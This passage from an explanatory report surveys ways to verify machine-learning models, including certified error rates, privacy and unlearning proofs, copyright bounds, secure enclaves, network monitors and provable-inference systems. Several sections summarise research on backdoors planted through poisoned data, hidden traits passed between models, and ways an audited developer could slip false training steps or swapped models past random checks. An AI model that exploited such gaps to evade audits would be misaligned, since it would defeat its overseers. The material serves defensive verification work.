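Suppose the regulator wants to approve models with a true error rate of up to t. It sets the pass mark at t + m, so that a good model rarely fails by chance. A model whose true error rate is above t + 2m would then pass only if its measured error rate were more than m below its true rate, which happens at most 0.07% of the time. A pass therefore certifies an error rate of at most t + 2m. The table shows the result for t = 5%, with the same 0.07% limit on each kind of mistake.

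| Fresh claims | Margin | Pass mark | A pass certifies an error rate of at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.3 points | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 7% | 9% |
| 40,000 | 1 point | 6% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 points | 5.2% | 5.4% |

A regulator that needs assurance from 10,000 claims that the error rate is at most 5% would have to set the pass mark at 3%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when errors are rare, so a more specialised formula would give tighter figures, especially for small samples.

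Certifying fairness takes more data. When the test measures the gap between two groups' approval rates, a pass guarantees only that the true gap is at most t + 4m, and the chance of a mistake is at most 4 · exp(−2nm²), where n is the size of the smaller group in the sample. If that group is 500 wheelchair users, keeping this limit near 0.1% requires a margin m of about 9 points. Even with t = 0, a pass would then allow a true gap of up to 36 points.

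The regulator also needs thousands of claims that the insurer couldn't have known about, along with the right decision on each. Claims filed after the commitment would qualify if independent adjusters assessed them. The audit normally reveals the test claims to the insurer, so the regulator can't reuse them for a new model. Luck and colleagues mention two alternatives to collecting fresh data each time. The regulator could keep the claims hidden with *secure multiparty computation*, which lets two parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs, or it could audit customers' real queries continuously.

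The guarantee must also account for failed attempts, because an insurer that could submit 100 bad models, each against a fresh sample of 10,000 claims, would have up to a 6.5% chance of getting one through. The guarantee covers the population that the regulator sampled, so it weakens if next year's claims are different.

### Why privacy needs another repair

Accuracy is a property of the finished model, so the regulator can measure it on claims it chooses. Testing the model on fresh claims can't verify differential privacy, because that depends on how the training procedure treats the training data, which necessarily come from the developer. Membership inference tests don't solve this problem, because they rely on assumptions about the hidden data that are hard to check.

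The ε that Confidential-DPproof certifies applies only to people with one record in the training data, and the proof doesn't check how many records each person has. By the group privacy rule, someone with ten records could have an ε of 5.5 instead of the certified 0.55. If the developer is an insurer, this can happen without dishonesty, since some policyholders file ten claims. A dishonest insurer could make the protection of chosen people far weaker than certified.

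Luck and colleagues suggest restoring the assumption by having the people in the dataset sign their own records, each with a different secret key. The insurer would then prove, without revealing the records, that each record has a valid signature from a different person. It couldn't count the same person twice, because it can't forge signatures.

This moves some of the trust to whoever issues the keys, who must make sure nobody has more than one. A policyholder's signature also doesn't cover the decision that the insurer's experts later attach to the claim, and the insurer's million past claims have no such signatures. Luck and colleagues leave open how to build the scheme efficiently and whether it would stop other ways of choosing the data.

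### Certifying the result

The commit-sample-prove procedure works because the regulator tests the trained model and can ignore how the insurer produced it. Other certificates apply the same idea where test data are scarce or correct answers are hard to obtain.

*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) gives a method for any user to check a published model against data from their own setting. The method covers algorithms that learn by querying averages over a population, such as the average gradient. The developer publishes the model together with every query the algorithm made and every answer it received. A user reruns the algorithm with these answers to confirm that it makes the same queries and produces the same model. The user then compares the answers with averages from their own sample. If they are all close enough, the model meets the algorithm's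 goal for the user's population, even if the developer trained it on very different data.

The user needs much less data than the developer. The developer's training algorithm bases each question on earlier answers, so it can start to fit the quirks of its sample. For k questions, guarding against this takes an amount of data that grows roughly with √k. The user checks a list of questions that was complete before they looked at their own data, so the amount they need grows only with log k. Training a model with 1,000 weights for 4,000 steps might involve four million questions, one per weight per step, in which case √k is 2,000 and the natural logarithm of k is about 15.

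This doesn't save computing time, because the user has to rerun the whole algorithm. Ngo and Kim prove these savings only for algorithms that draw fresh random numbers at most a few times, whereas ordinary training picks a new random batch at every step. The certificate reveals the model and the course of its training, so it would suit a public health agency better than the insurer, which wants to keep its model secret.

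In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) consider a verifier who must choose the better of two models when correct answers are hard to obtain. In their example, the models predict how proteins interact, and checking one prediction can take extensive laboratory work. As in refereed training, the verifier can consult two rivals, at least one of whom is honest.

In the simplest version, the verifier draws a sample of cases and asks both rivals for the correct answers and each model's predictions. If the rivals disagree anywhere, the verifier investigates one disputed case. Whoever was wrong about it must be the dishonest one, so the verifier accepts everything the other reported. Without the rivals' help, the verifier would need to investigate around 10,000 cases, rather than one, to compare the models' error rates to within one percentage point.

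An insurance regulator could use this method to choose between two vendors' models, with each vendor checking the other. But if both vendors report the same falsehood, the regulator has no disagreement to investigate. The method also needs a clear correct answer, which a disputed insurance claim may not have, and the better of two models may still be bad. If the regulator wants to detect tiny relative differences between two nearly perfect models, the vendors' work can grow exponentially. Canetti and colleagues show that no method that works for all models can avoid this, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard.

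*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* proposes certifying a score that warns of poor performance on new data, instead of an error rate. A model tends to do worse on new data if small changes to its weights sharply raise its error. The method makes a short series of such changes, each based on a few training records, and scores the model by how much the sharpness fluctuates. Across 1,152 image classifiers, this score tracked the gap between training and test error better than older measures did, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 compared with 0.58. In another test, a classifier with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, was as accurate on ordinary images as a clean one but scored about 16 times higher.

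The score takes so few steps to calculate that proving it requires relatively little computation. Based on Kaizen's timings, proving the score for one image classifier would take under 90 minutes, while proving its whole training would take about 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. The shorter proof establishes only that the developer calculated the score correctly. The link between the score and performance on new data is an experimental finding, and the verifier has to choose a score threshold by testing models of known quality on the same kind of task.

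Directional sharpness also requires authentic training data, so it doesn't address the problem that Luck and colleagues found. It could help when a trusted source has signed the data and fresh test cases are scarce. If the regulator suspects the insurer of choosing its data dishonestly, a fresh test set gives better evidence.

### What screening can miss

A fresh test measures only the behaviour the regulator thought to test, so the regulator might also ask the insurer to screen its training data for harmful content. The insurer could prove in zero knowledge that every committed record passed a filter. But recent experiments show that a model can pick up unwanted traits from data that passes such a filter.

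*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They told one model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on these numbers sometimes picked up the obsession, although the numbers never mentioned it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found the same effect with ordinary sentences that one model had paraphrased for another. Training on paraphrases from a dolphin-loving model raised the second model's preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 points when it contradicted the preference. Strictly checking that the paraphrases kept the original meaning didn't prevent the effect.

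Testing suspicious records separately can also miss a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that poisoned examples with little or no effect by themselves can create one when a developer mixes them with clean examples.

Content filters rely on anything harmful in a dataset being visible in its individual records. These experiments show that it can be hidden, but how widely the effects occur is still unclear. Most of the evidence on hidden traits involves a model learning from a copy of itself, and results are mixed when the two models differ. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA fine-tuning, but *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight new fine-tuning tasks. The latter also presents a method that identified and blocked the transfer of animal preferences without making the models worse at their tasks.

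*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it. If the insurer adds claims written by a language model to its dataset, the regulator could ask for a signed record of which model wrote them, then examine that model for unwanted traits. The record would cover only the sources the insurer declared, and showing that it used no others is a separate problem.

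## Can a developer prove that particular data did not shape a model?

Suppose Mary once sent the insurer a medical report and now asks how the report affected the claims model. The insurer could give one of three answers, each of which needs its own evidence: it never trained the model on the report, it did but has since removed its effect, or the report had only a limited influence.

### Proving that something is missing

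The insurer can show that a record was in its committed dataset by revealing only that record and about twenty hashes. Showing that it never used a record is harder, because the insurer must prove both that the record is missing from the committed dataset and that this dataset includes all the data it used for training.

The insurer can prove fairly easily that Mary's record is not on its list. If it sorts its hashes, proves that they are in order and builds the Merkle tree from them, it can reveal two neighbouring hashes that Mary's would fall between. Proving that the list is complete is harder, because a file that the insurer used but never listed doesn't appear in the tree. Training Witnesses lets a verifier search for included or excluded text, but its random replays can miss a few undeclared batches. A zero-knowledge proof of the whole run rules out such batches, because it shows that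 the final weights follow from the committed data and the starting weights. If the starting weights came from an earlier model, that model needs a proof too.

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) applies this to a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training on stolen customer records. The bank commits to its records before training. The company commits to its own dataset and proves every training step, and an auditor checks each training record against the bank's commitment without seeing the record's contents. In tests with known mixtures of data, the system identified every bank record and flagged no others. Each check took 4.5 milliseconds and 20 kilobytes, so checking a million records would take about 75 minutes and 20 gigabytes.

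The system covers only linear and logistic regression. Its training proof uses commitments to the columns of the data table, while its membership checks use commitments to the rows. Sharma assumes that both describe the same table, but the system does not yet enforce this. Sharma's top priority for future work is a commitment scheme that links the two. The checks also detect only exact matches, so they would miss a summary of Mary's report or a copy with one digit changed.

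### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that neither the weights nor the training record can establish whether particular data shaped a model, because different datasets can produce the same weights. A training step uses only the average gradient of its batch, so two examples with gradients of 2 and 6 produce the same update as two with gradients of 3 and 5, since both pairs average 4.

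Large batches make near matches common. If individual gradients have variance σ² and a batch holds b records, Chebyshev's inequality limits how often the batch average strays from the population average by t or more:

Pr[ |batch average − population average| ≥ t ] ≤ σ² / (b · t²)

With σ = 1 and t = 0.1, the limit is 40% for batches of 250 and 1% for batches of 10,000. Two independent batches of 10,000 therefore have at least a 98% chance of being within 0.2 of each other, even if they share no records.

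Thudi and colleagues used this reasoning to prove that, however small the verifier's tolerance, almost every dataset is part of a larger one whose training record would also fit a completely separate dataset. The proof assumes that the developer can choose the batch size and collect unlimited data. In an experiment on a small digit classifier with batches of 1,000, they matched single training steps to within about 0.000001 without using a given image. A record that replays correctly and omits Mary's report therefore doesn't prove that the insurer trained without it.

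A match within a tolerance doesn't necessarily identify the data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) argues that a verifier can still easily detect the known substitutions because their gradients aren't close enough to the originals. Exact matches may exist in theory, but finding one made of valid data, such as images with pixel values from 0 to 255, is not trivial. This makes current forging methods less worrying, but someone may still find a better one.

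A verifier can make substitution harder by requiring an exact replay and a random seed that the developer can't control. *zkUnlearner* (2025) combines zero-knowledge proofs with defences against two known substitution methods, one of which depends on the developer controlling the random sampling. These measures don't help a verifier who has only the weights.

### Can Mary prove that the insurer used her report?

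Mary could instead try to disprove the insurer's claim with membership inference. A judge would need to know how often the test would flag a model trained without the report. In a privacy audit, the auditor can count such false alarms because they know which canaries went into the training data. Mary would have to train models without the report, but outsiders don't know the rest of the data, and retraining a large model costs too much. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that evidence like hers is therefore unsound.

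Testing the same model on other records doesn't solve this. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, half of all models trained without a certain text still predict it perfectly, but no model does this for any other unseen text. Testing on the other texts would therefore give an estimated false positive rate of zero, when the true rate for the disputed text is 50%.

To test whether a model was trained on a text, researchers often compare it with texts written after the model's training, but newer texts differ in topic and wording. An author could instead compare a published article with its unpublished drafts, but the model may have learned the published version from other websites that quoted it. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership inference tests often flag records that only resemble the training data, which gives an accused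 developer a way to discredit the tests in court.

*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that limits the expected share of false accusations among flagged records. At a limit of 5%, about 50 of 1,000 flagged records could be wrong. That may be useful for screening a large collection, but a judge couldn't use it to determine how likely the test was to err on Mary's report.

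Data owners can get sound evidence by preparing in advance. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article before publishing it. Later, it ranks all one billion possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. If the model never trained on the number, the true one is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The chance that it lands in the top k is therefore at most

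k / 1,000,000,000

A place in the top 1,000 would happen by luck at most one time in a million. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks, and long passages that the model reproduces word for word, since a model is unlikely to produce those by chance. But even if all these tests find nothing, the developer hasn't proved that it didn't use the data, because a model can train on a text without memorising it.

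### Removing data after training

Laws such as the EU's data protection regulation let people ask for the deletion of their data, and developers have responded with *machine unlearning*, which aims to remove a record's effect from a trained model. Retraining from scratch without the record does this completely, but *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) notes that it often takes too much computation. One way to save work is to split the data into, say, twenty parts, train a model on each and combine their answers. Deleting a record then requires retraining only one of the twenty models.

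*Certified unlearning* adjusts the existing weights instead, with a limit on how much the result can differ from retraining. Let A be the training procedure, U the removal procedure, and D − x the dataset without record x. The removal is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every dataset D, every record x in it and every set S of possible weights,

Pr[U(A(D), D, x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D − x) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) introduced this definition with δ = 0.

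This standard for forgetting closely resembles differential privacy, and a model trained with differential privacy already meets it without any removal. By this standard, VaultGemma has "forgotten" each of its training sequences at ε = 2, although it trained on all of them. A program can also meet the standard without differential privacy. For example, a program that answers by looking up the most similar past claim isn't differentially private, but it can forget a claim perfectly by deleting it.

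For simple models, the removal can be a single calculation. Suppose a one-weight model predicts the average cost of three claims, which cost 2, 4 and 9 (in thousands of dollars). Training minimises

(w − 2)² + (w − 4)² + (w − 9)²

and gives w = 5. To remove the claim for 9, the insurer drops the last term. At w = 5, the slope of the remaining error is 2 · 3 + 2 · 1 = 8, and it changes by 4 for each unit of w. Moving back by 8 ÷ 4 = 2 gives w = 3, which is exactly what retraining on the other two claims would give.

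In logistic regression the slope doesn't change at a constant rate, so this step leaves a small error that could still reveal something about the deleted record. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) describes hiding this error by adding noise either to the error function, in an amount based on the largest slope that could remain, or to the updated weights. According to *Hard to Forget* (2021), the original algorithms cover linear models with a convex error function and a penalty for large weights.

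Certified unlearning is harder for neural networks because their error functions have many low points, which *SoK* (2026) calls a key barrier. The paper lists newer methods that give guarantees for networks, using noisy fine-tuning or approximate versions of the step above. Some of these methods depend on mathematical conditions that a verifier would need to check for the specific model.

Even perfect removal can expose the deleted record to someone who saw the old model. In the example, anyone who knows that w was 5 with three claims and 3 after one was deleted can calculate the cost of the deleted claim, 3 · 5 − 2 · 3 = 9. The definition doesn't rule this out, because it only compares the new model with a retrained one.

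As with differential privacy, the guarantee is about the procedure, so the final weights can't show that the developer removed a record. Thudi and colleagues point out that if the old weights could also have come from training without the record, a test of the weights alone would let the developer do nothing and claim success. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) explains that a developer might be tempted to do this because retraining is expensive and the new model may behave quite differently. The regulator therefore needs proof that the insurer ran the certified procedure on the committed model and data. If the method relies on noise in the original training, the proof has to cover that training too.

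### Limiting the influence of a copyrighted work

A developer that can't avoid or remove certain data may still be able to limit their influence. Differential privacy does this for any unit of data. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed *near access-freeness*, a related guarantee for copyrighted works. To prove infringement in the United States, a copyright owner must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. The guarantee therefore compares the model with a "safe" model that trained without the work. A model is k-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt and every set E of outputs,

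Pr[model's output is in E] ≤ 2^k · Pr[safe model's output is in E]

With a bound of k = 10 bits, the bounded model can be at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as the safe model to produce any given output. If the safe model would produce a certain page of a novel by accident once in a trillion attempts, the bounded model can produce it at most about once in a billion. But if a user pastes the page into the prompt and asks for it to be repeated, the safe model will probably comply, and the bound allows the bounded model to do the same. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since nobody would blame a word processor for text that its user pasted in.

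One way to meet the definition is to split the data in two, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each half. For every possible output, the developer takes the smaller of the two probabilities, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. In this simplified example, each half contains one novel that its model has memorised:

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller value | Combined model |
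|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Novel B | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything else | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The combined model never outputs either novel, and every other output becomes twice as likely as before, so k is 1 bit. Unlike differential privacy, this method needs no added noise. The weights may contain whole books as long as the outputs don't reveal them, so a verifier would need evidence that the live service combines the models.

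*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to large language models. At each token, the method blends the predictions of a powerful model with those of a small one trained only on openly licensed text, and limits how far the blended predictions can differ from the small model's. With Llama 3.1 70B, this closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models, and generation took about 1.1 times as long. In biographies generated this way, 53% of the factual claims were supported, compared with 9% for the small model alone.

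This reduction in copying is mainly an experimental result, and the formal guarantee explains little of it. The total limits in the tests ranged from 20 to 4,000 for a 200-token text, and even a 20-bit limit that applied to every output would let an output become about a million times as likely. The default version limits only the average divergence, so a particular passage can exceed the limit.

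### Why copyright doesn't reduce to a number of bits

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that such bounds are both too strict and too lenient. They are too strict because copyright protects an author's expression but leaves facts and ideas free. It also permits some copying of expression, as when the US Supreme Court accepted 2 Live Crew's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" as fair use. A model that stays close to one that was not trained on the song may be unable to write the parody.

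Training that song's safe model on the song doesn't solve the problem. The final model must also stay close to the safe models for all other works, and if any of those wasn't trained on the song, staying close to it will still suppress the parody.

The bounds allow too much copying when protected expression reaches the model through another work. For example, Andy Warhol made 16 portraits of the singer Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits but not the photograph could still infringe her copyright. Vyas and colleagues assume that the developer can keep all copies of a work out of the safe model's training data, and they suggest grouping related works. They say that their method can't rule out infringement in every setting, and they leave open whether courts will accept it.

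In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) cites a more basic legal objection by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied it from elsewhere. Cohen agrees that this defence fails, but values the definition for making similar outputs less likely.

Cohen also proved that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let users recover training works word for word. The bound applies to each answer separately, so the leakage adds up over a conversation. At 10 bits per answer, a thousand answers could reveal 10,000 bits, enough for about 1,250 characters of plain text. In the method that combines two models, k varies with the prompt, and a prompt that mentions only a book's unprotected ideas can make k too large to be useful. A sound guarantee would have to cover the user's whole interaction with the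 model, including prompts based on unprotected ideas.

### The clean-room alternative

Cohen proposes a definition based on *clean-room design*, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description of what it must do, without seeing the original. A user is blameless at level β if, for every copyrighted work, their probability of copying it would be at most β using a model trained without that work or anything derived from it. The developer promises these users that their probability of copying anything with the real model is at most κ.

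Cohen proves that differential privacy provides this protection if the dataset is "golden", meaning that no two items in it derive from the same copyrighted work. It may include the *Abbey Road* album cover or a parody of it, but not both. Removing a work then removes at most one item, so training on it raises the chance of copying it by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. Adding up the risks for all N copyrighted works behind the dataset gives

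κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ

Suppose ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ is negligible. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk of copying, which requires a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A novelist who accepts only a one-in-a-billion risk needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. Cohen gives looser targets of about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, but these seem to leave out the factor e^ε. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user can achieve a β of about 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. Only 10⁻⁹ is low enough for the toast, and neither is low enough for the novel. With 20,000 works and ε = 2, a 1% risk requires a β of about 7 × 10⁻⁸.

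The theorem suits fine-tuning on tens of thousands of carefully chosen items. Cohen calls a golden dataset large enough for pretraining "hopeless". VaultGemma's training data, for example, wouldn't qualify because Google split long documents into several sequences.

A verifier could check the differential privacy with a proof of training, but deciding whether one work derives from another takes legal judgement, and nobody, including the user, can check whether the user is blameless. Cohen therefore suggests a simpler rule, under which the developer pays for copying if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts for both sides could count how often it appears, provided that the developer hands over the complete dataset.

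## Can an outsider tell that the certified run produced the model in use?

Mary sees only the letter rejecting her claim, not the insurer's training run or the model's weights. A certificate about training helps her only if the certified run produced the certified weights and those weights produced the decision. A zero-knowledge proof of training establishes the link from run to weights because the statement it proves identifies the final weights. These proofs are still too slow for large models. Special hardware can establish the link faster, but with a weaker guarantee.

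### Signed reports from a chip

A *secure enclave* is an area of a chip that runs code in isolation and signs a report of which code it ran. The chip is designed so that even the machine's administrator can't use ordinary software to read or change what happens inside.

The report contains a *measurement*, which the chip builds up as the machine starts. Before each program runs, the chip hashes it together with the measurement so far:

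new measurement = hash(old measurement, next program)

The insurer's machine might load its firmware, then an operating system, then the training program. A change to any of them changes the final measurement. The chip's maker gave the chip a secret signing key at the factory and signed the matching public key. The regulator sends the chip a fresh random number, so that the insurer can't reuse an old report, and the chip signs the number together with the measurement. The regulator checks both signatures and compares the measurement with that of the approved program.

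To link the run to the weights, the training program must also hash the data it reads and the weights it produces, and include both hashes in the report. The report doesn't show that the program is correct. If the code shuffles its batches but calculates ε for independent draws, the chip signs the result anyway. The regulator therefore needs to read the source code to check for such errors, and compile it to confirm that it produces the program the chip measured.

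Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a similar chain of measurements for protecting model weights and users' prompts. A separate key server checks the report and releases the decryption keys only if the machine is running reviewed code. Not all AI chips fully support enclaves, so the protected environment contains only a small program that loads and runs the model. Anthropic is also exploring designs in which other parties check the code and run their own key servers, so that outsiders would help decide which machines to trust.

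### Private training on unprotected graphics chips

Training a large model takes graphics processors, and few of them have good enclaves. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* that only the newest platforms, such as Nvidia's B200, fully support them. The older H100 has to encrypt data on its way in and out, which slows training considerably, and the A100 has no enclave at all. Many ordinary server processors have enclaves, but running all of DP-SGD inside one took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long in the paper's language-model tests.

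Their design, published in September 2026, divides each training step between an enclave on the main processor and graphics chips that nobody has to trust:

1. The enclave sends out the current weights and determines which records belong to the batch.
2. The graphics chips compute each record's gradient, clip it, average the results and commit to the average.
3. The enclave secretly decides at random whether to recompute the step, with a probability of 10% in the main setting.
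4. The enclave generates the noise, adds it and updates the weights.

The developer can't reduce the noise or change the weights between steps, because the enclave controls both. When training ends, the enclave releases the final weights with a certificate that every step it checked was consistent with the declared procedure. When Ge and colleagues fine-tuned language models this way, training took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training.

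The enclave and the graphics chips round differently, so this design must also tolerate some difference between their results. To restrict what a developer could hide within that tolerance, the enclave keeps a running total of the differences and stops the run if the total exceeds a fixed limit. The original proof-of-learning method had no such limit.

As with any random replay, a few large false changes can escape detection. At a 10% checking rate, ten false steps have a 35% chance of all escaping, and fifty have a 0.5% chance. Ge and colleagues tested whether fifty false steps would improve a model enough to be worth the risk to a developer. Accuracy or text quality improved by less than a point in five of their six tasks, and by about 2.3 points in the sixth. They also used membership inference and found no measurable extra leakage.

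The privacy guarantee itself is much more fragile. If M of T steps are false and the dataset has N records, the worst-case ε grows to ε′, where approximately

ε′ / ε ≈ √(1 + (M/T) · (4N² − 1))

For the insurer's million claims and a run of 10,000 steps, a single false step multiplies ε by about 20,000. The noise is designed to hide one record's small share of a batch, but a false step could depend entirely on Mary's claim. Ge and colleagues reply that a company seeking accuracy has little reason to use false steps to expose one person. That is reasonable, but it makes the certified ε depend on the developer's motives. Checking every step would remove this assumption but take roughly as long as training inside the enclave. Graphics chips with their own enclaves would avoid most of that delay.

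### When the developer owns the machines

An enclave report can be trusted only if nobody has extracted the chip's signing key or tampered with its protected memory. In 2025, university researchers with physical access to servers broke enclave products from several leading chip makers, and in some cases could then produce reports that passed as genuine. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop such physical attacks. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the declared protection of Nvidia's H100 also excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

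This exclusion makes sense for the usual customer, who rents a server and wants to keep a cloud company's staff or other tenants away from its data. Anthropic accepts it too, and relies on its computing providers for physical security. But when a regulator receives a report from the insurer's own data centre, the insurer whose claim is being checked has unlimited access to the chip.

To restore the assumption, someone other than the developer has to guard the hardware. The insurer could train on rented machines and have the cloud company confirm that the chip named in the report is in its building, since an ordinary report identifies a chip but not its location. A developer that insists on its own data centre could accept unannounced inspections and sealed enclosures that reveal tampering. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, recommends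 such enclosures. It also warns that reports from trusted chips are probably not enough on their own against a hostile state that controls the data centre.

### Monitors that the auditor owns

The auditor could instead install its own device on the developer's network cables to record hashes of the traffic, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose. They would check the recorded run with zero-knowledge proofs, but the auditor could also replay samples on a trusted cluster.

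With a network monitor, the auditor doesn't need to trust a signing key inside the developer's hardware. The auditor can build the monitor, inspect it and take it away for testing. But the auditor has to be sure that no unmonitored cable exists, and the developer has to be sure that its secrets can't leak through the monitor. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions open-source designs as one way to reassure developers.

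The device can't observe what happens inside a machine, so it suits large language models, which train on many connected machines, better than the insurer's claims model. The claims model might train on a single server, in which case the device would record only the data going in and the weights coming out. Power sensors can add a rough picture of what a machine is doing. Because the picture is rough, it reveals few trade secrets, but it also can't be used to identify a particular set of weights.

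The same kind of monitor can help check that answers come from the certified weights. If it records every answer that leaves the data centre, the auditor can pick some at random afterwards and have a trusted cluster recompute them with those weights. Recomputing 300 answers gives a 95% chance of finding a substitution that affects 1% of all recorded answers. As with training, this requires the computation to be repeatable despite rounding.

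### Proving that the weights gave the answer

Someone with no access to the data centre can instead check a proof that comes with the answer. The provider commits to its weights once, then attaches to each reply a zero-knowledge proof that those weights produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money, which such a proof could reveal. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare.

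The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta with 400 billion weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token, and the prover's work grows with the smaller number. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures:

| Item | Result |
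|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving speed on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| GPU time compared with ordinary serving | About 72 times on average, 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.8 MB |
| Checking a proof on an ordinary processor | 17 to 21 seconds |

The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described zero-knowledge proofs of language-model answers as thousands of times slower than producing the answers. FlashProve is much faster, reaching 110 tokens per second by proving 24 requests together. For a single request, the speed falls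 to about 17 tokens per second, as Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, so proving 1,000 tokens takes about a minute. A service that proved a million full-length requests a day would still need about 108 H100s just for the proofs.

The proofs also establish less than the headline suggests. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that, by default, each proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after a given stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and FlashProve doesn't check that random selection. If the provider cuts a reply short, the shortened version still passes.

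FlashProve's soundness, completeness and zero-knowledge properties have computer-checked proofs in Lean. Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the written protocol, the Lean version and the running code all match. FlashProve has two programs for checking proofs, a fast one and a slow one written in Lean, and they agreed on every test. The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified. A mistake there shouldn't let a false proof pass a sound checker, but it could leak information about the weights.

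### Which version of the model?

FlashProve's proofs cover a whole-number version of Llama 4 Maverick, made from weights already rounded to four bits each. On two sets of text, the whole-number version's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If a provider serves the usual version but proves answers using the whole-number one, an honest answer can fail verification. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the failure itself can reveal something about the hidden computation.

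Solberg's solution is to serve exactly the version that the proof describes. His system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including the random choice of tokens and where the reply ends. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion weights. The whole-number version of that model has the same top choice as the original at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on general-knowledge and arithmetic tests, so a different token often does little harm. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model's weights, so it suits open-weight models.

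Song leaves the service as it is and records its intermediate results. After each reply, the provider proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation are correct to within normal rounding error. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. The check would catch a provider that sent the whole request to a cheaper model, but not one that substituted a few tokens. If the limit is lowered to a tenth, each proof takes about 6.6 times as much work. The prototype is far from practical, since proving a reply from a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

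### Checks without a full proof

*TOPLOC* records short fingerprints of a model's internal values while it generates text. Another party with the same weights and prompt can recompute the values and compare them, using a fraction of the computation needed to generate the text. In tests, the method detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, without false alarms. It works for open models, but the insurer's customers can't use it because they don't have the weights of the insurer's model.

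*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks a random path through the network. The server commits to all the model's internal values. The client picks one output value and checks it against the values that feed into it. For example, if two inputs are 2 and 3 and their weights are 4 and 1, the result before any further processing must be 4 · 2 + 1 · 3 = 11. The client then picks one of those inputs, checks it the same way, and continues back to the original question. Checking isolated values would work less well, because differences between two models tend to appear only in the later layers.

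This takes the server only milliseconds, while a full proof takes minutes. In tests by Anchuri and colleagues, the check caught every substitution between models that behaved very differently, including versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. But it could easily miss a small change, and it reveals some of the weights. They conjecture that it is secure against a server that invents internal values, based on the fact that the attacks they tried failed. A regulator could run such checks privately on many of the insurer's decisions, so even a modest chance of detection each time would add up.

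### What can change after certification

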